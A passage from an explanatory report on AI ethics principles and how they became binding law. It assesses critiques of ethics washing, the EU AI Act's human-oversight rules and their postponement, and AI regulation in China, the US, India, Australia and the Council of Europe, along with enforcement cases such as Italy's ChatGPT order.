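In her own interview with Tech Monitor, Daly repeated the report's point that existing law already applied to AI, at least in the EU and the UK, and gave consumer protection law as an example. She thought governments should find out which uses existing law covers badly before writing new laws, and she didn't think they had really done so. Gutierrez made a similar point about the United States, saying recent studies had found that about 88% of the regulatory gaps created by AI required only clarifying or amending existing rules. These remarks weaken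 the idea that ethics principles were filling a gap where no law applied. They don't show that anyone was enforcing the existing law, and Daly said in the same interview that industry sometimes uses ethics to fend off regulation.

### Ethics and power

Daly later questioned the whole approach with Monique Mann, another of the eight authors, and Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland. In *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021) argue that lists of principles direct attention to the AI system and away from the organisation that owns it. A system can be reliable, traceable and fair by the usual measures while its owner behaves unethically in other ways. Complying with ethics frameworks also costs money, which favours rich companies. Google had announced a service advising others on ethics, despite controversies over its own conduct.

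As an alternative they propose "Good Data", which has four "pillars":

- **Community:** people and communities control data about themselves and use it to make their own decisions.
- **Rights:** anyone collecting data respects human rights and the natural world.
- **Usability:** data is fair, transparent and fit for its purpose, and communities can use it without depending on outside experts.
- **Politics:** citizens use data to challenge the existing political and economic order.

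Facial recognition illustrates the difference. A company following a fairness principle might try to make its system equally accurate for all groups. Daly, Devitt and Mann would first ask whether anyone should use the system at all, and who would gain power from it.

Some criticisms of the lists also apply to their pillars. Fairness and transparency reappear under usability. The authors acknowledge that a community's priorities may conflict with an individual member's, but they give no procedure for settling the conflict. They also admit that they don't know what social and economic structures would make Good Data possible. In the meantime they recommend gradual steps, including law, education, corporate responsibility and resistance by technology workers. These steps are much less radical than their criticism of capitalism would suggest.

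Gijs van Maanen, a researcher at Utrecht University, also wants to replace ethics with politics. His example is an American commission on medical research in the 1970s, whose members came from very different backgrounds but could usually agree on what to do in specific cases. They began to disagree when they discussed the moral reasoning behind their decisions. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) concludes that researchers should study particular cases closely and call this work "politics", a label that companies would find harder to use in their public relations. That last claim is doubtful, since a company can talk about "community" as easily as "fairness".

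Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that companies were using the word "ethics" to support deregulation, but warned that critics had started to trivialise moral philosophy as a whole, which she called "ethics bashing". Daly, Devitt and Mann accept this warning but still avoid the word "ethics" because of its history in these debates. Van Maanen replies that ethics may be limited as a tool, since ethicists have been unable to resist its misuse.

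Bietti's warning is sound. Anyone who argues that marginalised communities deserve more power is making a moral claim and needs a way to defend it. Daly, Devitt and Mann themselves set out a moral theory in which some values may be objective and others depend on culture.

Much of the disagreement between these four views is about values, but two of the questions are factual. The first is whether voluntary principles turn into law. Jobin and Larsson have good reason to be patient with them if they do; otherwise, Wagner and Metzinger's suspicion is well founded. The second is whether law changes what companies and governments do with AI. The case for binding rules depends on the answer, as does how serious the warning about law washing is. Even a law that worked might not satisfy Daly, Devitt and Mann if it left the same companies in control.

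### How people used the report

The work's own authors have made the clearest use of it. Daly, Devitt and Mann cite the 2019 report for the range of governments, companies and religious institutions that had issued AI principles. They cite the revised chapter, then awaiting publication, for its account of the American order and for law washing, a term two of the three had helped introduce. In the press, Tech Monitor quoted Daly and Hagendorff on soft law but did not mention the report.

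Larsson cites the 2019 report once, in a footnote, as his source for which Chinese universities and companies supported the Beijing AI Principles. He does not cite it for its main finding about legal force, even though his article is about the relationship between guidelines and law. Van Maanen cites Wagner's 2018 essay on ethics washing but neither version of the joint work. A note in Wagner's essay credits the term to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a Cambridge conference in May 2018.

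## Did principles become law, and did law change conduct?

The EU has turned several of its 2019 ethics requirements into binding law, though it has postponed many of the resulting duties. China has adopted binding rules one technology at a time. In the United States most new AI law comes from the states, while India and Australia still rely mainly on voluntary guidance and general laws. There is less evidence on whether law changed conduct, and most of it comes from individual cases.

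### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Human oversight is the clearest example of a principle that became law. The EU expert group described three forms of it in 2019: a person takes part in every decision, monitors the system while it runs, or keeps overall control of when and how an organisation uses it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024.

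In the Act's preamble, lawmakers ask readers to take the expert group's guidelines into account and repeat the group's explanation of human oversight, as *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal publication In Principle, points out. This is better evidence of influence than the order of events, because the lawmakers acknowledged their source. Burri similarly argues in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that the 2021 proposal absorbed ethical norms directly into domestic law, bypassing international law. He helped write the IEEE's ethics treatise, so he had some stake in showing that such documents matter.

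Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
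- disregard or reverse it
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt from this rule where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The principle became narrower when it became law. The expert group addressed AI in general, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and puts the main duty on the provider. In Principle also found a gap in the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people but never directly requires them to have oversight. In Principle still concludes that they must, because they have to follow the provider's instructions, which must include oversight measures. That is probably the right reading, though a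 careless provider could leave the measures out.

Making human oversight a legal requirement also does not settle what "effective" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for judging when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to applying Article 14. Daly and colleagues wanted governments to provide this kind of practical help.

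### Postponed duties and a new ban

Article 14 was due to start applying to many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

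The EU gave practical reasons: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess compliance. The EU was also under political pressure. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. By Larsson's test, strong industry resistance at this stage would suggest that companies had wanted principles instead of law. The result is mixed, because some companies did resist, but late standards do make it harder for any company to comply.

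The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

The same regulation added a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It applies to tools designed for these purposes, and to general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

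The expert group removed "red lines" from its guidelines in 2019, but some similar bans later became law. The AI Act's first prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, cover some forms of social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Both are close to items on the list of red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had worked on. Autonomous weapons were also on that list, but the Act does not cover them because it excludes military uses.

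### China's rules and the 2025 goal

China has largely met its 2017 goal of having AI laws and ethical norms in place by 2025, through separate rules for different technologies:

| In force | What the rules cover |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Recommendation algorithms |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered media |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content |

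The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called the earlier rules some of the first major moves by an AI power to govern the technology. They require companies, for example, to tell users when a service uses recommendation algorithms and to explain the algorithms' purpose, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The government has since added rules on AI services that imitate human personalities and emotions.

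Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* compares this record with the 2017 plan and concludes that the framework has "largely taken shape". It also lists 2021 laws on data security and personal information. China still has no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a November report on official plans to speed up work on comprehensive legislation.

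It is harder to show that China's ethics principles produced these rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the generative AI measures overlap heavily with earlier regulations on content moderation, cybersecurity and algorithms. Much of their content may therefore come from China's existing control of the internet. The rules match the principles most closely in method. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that regulators deal with each technology as it emerges so that they can respond faster, an approach that closely resembles the "agile governance" principle of 2019.

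### The United States

The Office of Management and Budget issued its final guidance under President Trump's 2019 order in November 2020. President Biden's October 2023 order instead required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Executive orders bind agencies and sometimes companies, but the next president can revoke them immediately.

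Congress has passed little law specific to AI. One exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. States have gone further. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but later postponed its start date. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. That month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy.

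The newest federal initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes its commitments as voluntary. The United States has therefore moved from principles to law and also from law back to voluntary promises.

### India, Australia and the Council of Europe

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published seven principles for responsible AI in February 2021, almost nine months before Cambridge put the 2021 chapter online. The chapter's statement that India had no articulated principles was therefore out of date when the chapter went online. It was defensible when written, because NITI Aayog had only circulated a discussion draft, in July 2020, a few weeks before the authors last consulted their sources.

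Daly and colleagues expected India to adopt AI principles after a data protection law, but the principles came first. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the government issued its rules in November 2025, with most duties due to start in 2027. The Act lets the government exempt state agencies, which was one of the concerns Daly and colleagues had about the earlier bill. India's current AI Governance Guidelines, also from November 2025, are voluntary, and the committee that drafted them saw no need yet for a separate AI law. But India has had binding rules on AI since February 2026, when it began requiring online platforms to label synthetic media.

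Australia came close to making its principles mandatory. In September 2024 the government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 set these aside in favour of existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute. A narrower duty, due to begin on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make significant decisions with personal information. This is a limited version of the Australian Human Rights Commission's proposal that people be told when AI is in use.

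The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. By the end of 2025, too few had done so. The treaty also gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

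### Did law change conduct?

In one well-documented case, law changed a company's conduct within a month. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, citing the GDPR. It objected that OpenAI had not informed people properly, had no adequate legal basis for training on their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, and the authority then listed the changes it wanted. By the time OpenAI restored access on 28 April, it had added clearer information, a way for people in Europe to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check for Italian users.

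Given the timing, the order very likely caused these changes. But OpenAI did not withdraw or retrain the model, and the episode did not settle whether it had trained the model lawfully. The case also supports Daly and colleagues' point that existing law applied to AI.

San Francisco's facial recognition ban of May 2019 is a less encouraging example. Douglas MacMillan reported in the Washington Post in May 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times since the ban. The searches produced no matches. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rules and that the department had not authorised them. The department faced no consequences from the city.

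Only five requests are known from about five years. The ban may have prevented far more, or it may have changed very little, since Daly and colleagues reported that the police did not seem to be using the technology before the ban. We can't tell from this case how much the ban achieved, but officers were able to get around a clear and binding rule without serious consequences.

In a larger case, users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X created large numbers of sexual images of real people around the start of 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce serious risks from its service. X announced restrictions, but BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, reported that they did not cover Grok's built-in assistant. The European Commission opened an investigation in January, but it had not produced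 results when Tech Policy Press published *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*.

European politicians disagreed about what had gone wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, thought existing laws were enough to secure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Michael McNamara, one of the members leading the European Parliament's work on the Omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law. Both were partly right, because the Digital Services Act covered Grok as part of X, where the problem was slow enforcement, but did not cover separate nudification apps, as Tech Policy Press points out. The new ban fills that gap, but it took effect only three days ago, and nobody can yet say whether it works.

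These cases support the 2021 chapter's modest claim that legal force does not guarantee better conduct. We can't infer from them how often law works, because journalists are more likely to report a dramatic order or an embarrassing breach than a company that quietly drops a product on its lawyers' advice. A proper test would compare similar organisations before and after a rule took effect, or with and without it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would be the obvious subject, but they don't apply until the end of 2027.

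The three cases suggest that an authority's power to act quickly matters. Italy's regulator could order processing to stop before finishing its investigation, and OpenAI had a large market to lose.

### The authors' claims in December 2026

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments were moving from principles towards law | Held | Binding rules in the EU and China, though with delays and reversals elsewhere |
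| India was the outlier | Held when written, outdated by publication | Government principles appeared in February 2021 |
| Australia was a follower | Partly held | It borrowed principles from others but did not follow the EU into a general AI law |
| The EU would try to export its rules | Partly held | Wide legal reach, but limited imitation |
| Large powers would set the agenda | Partly held | They lead, but smaller states and regional bodies also make rules |
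| Jurisdiction shopping might already be happening | Untested | Theory and warnings, but no count of actual moves |

The EU's rules spread abroad through legal reach and through imitation by other governments. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to any provider selling AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Imitation has been mixed. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's "high-risk" one. Australia considered a similar approach and set it aside, and the American federal government has moved in the opposite direction. The EU's postponement may make its model less attractive to other governments.

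Daly and colleagues asked whether "might is right" would prevail on the global agenda. China has since promoted an international body of its own, and its lawmakers ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). This step shows ambition, but other countries still have to accept the organisation's lead. South Korea's law and the Council of Europe's treaty suggest that smaller states can shape rules too, though both draw partly on European ideas that a large bloc had already adopted.

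Researchers have theorised about jurisdiction shopping more than they have measured it. *AI regulation* models it as a game in which a government sets rules, companies comply or try to evade them, and the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. In this model, companies may also share their gains with places that offer laxer rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that jurisdiction shopping is becoming important and compares it to merchants docking further along the coast to avoid a king's tax. Neither work counts the companies that have moved.

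The AI Act makes it less useful for a company to move development to a country with laxer rules, since the Act's rules for products sold in Europe apply wherever the products are developed. It does much less about AI developed in such a country for use outside the EU, which was closer to Daly and her co-authors' concern about "less ethical" countries.

### What the restriction to narrow AI left out

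The 2019 report covered only narrow AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal also contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, which people can use for tasks as different as homework and software development. OpenAI released ChatGPT three and a half years after the report, and lawmakers then began writing rules for such models. EU lawmakers added duties to the proposal during negotiations, and these have applied since August 2025.

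Rules for narrow AI usually depend on a system's purpose, so a recruitment tool is high-risk but a spam filter is not. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer may not know whether a customer will use it to sort job applications or write poems. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for model developers, who must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems built with these models, but not to the models themselves.

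This also changes who enforces the law. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model. A comparison of national governments, like Daly and colleagues', would leave out much of this enforcement.

The restriction never fitted the documents very well. The 2019 report mentioned OpenAI's charter, whose stated mission concerned AI that outperforms humans at economically valuable work, and the Beijing principles, which covered superintelligence, but it had excluded the technology that made these texts distinctive.

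Cutting most of the corporate material from the 2021 chapter now looks like a loss as well. Only a few companies develop the most powerful models, and their own safety policies have become part of the law. Under California's 2025 law, a large developer must write and publish its own safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for not following that framework.
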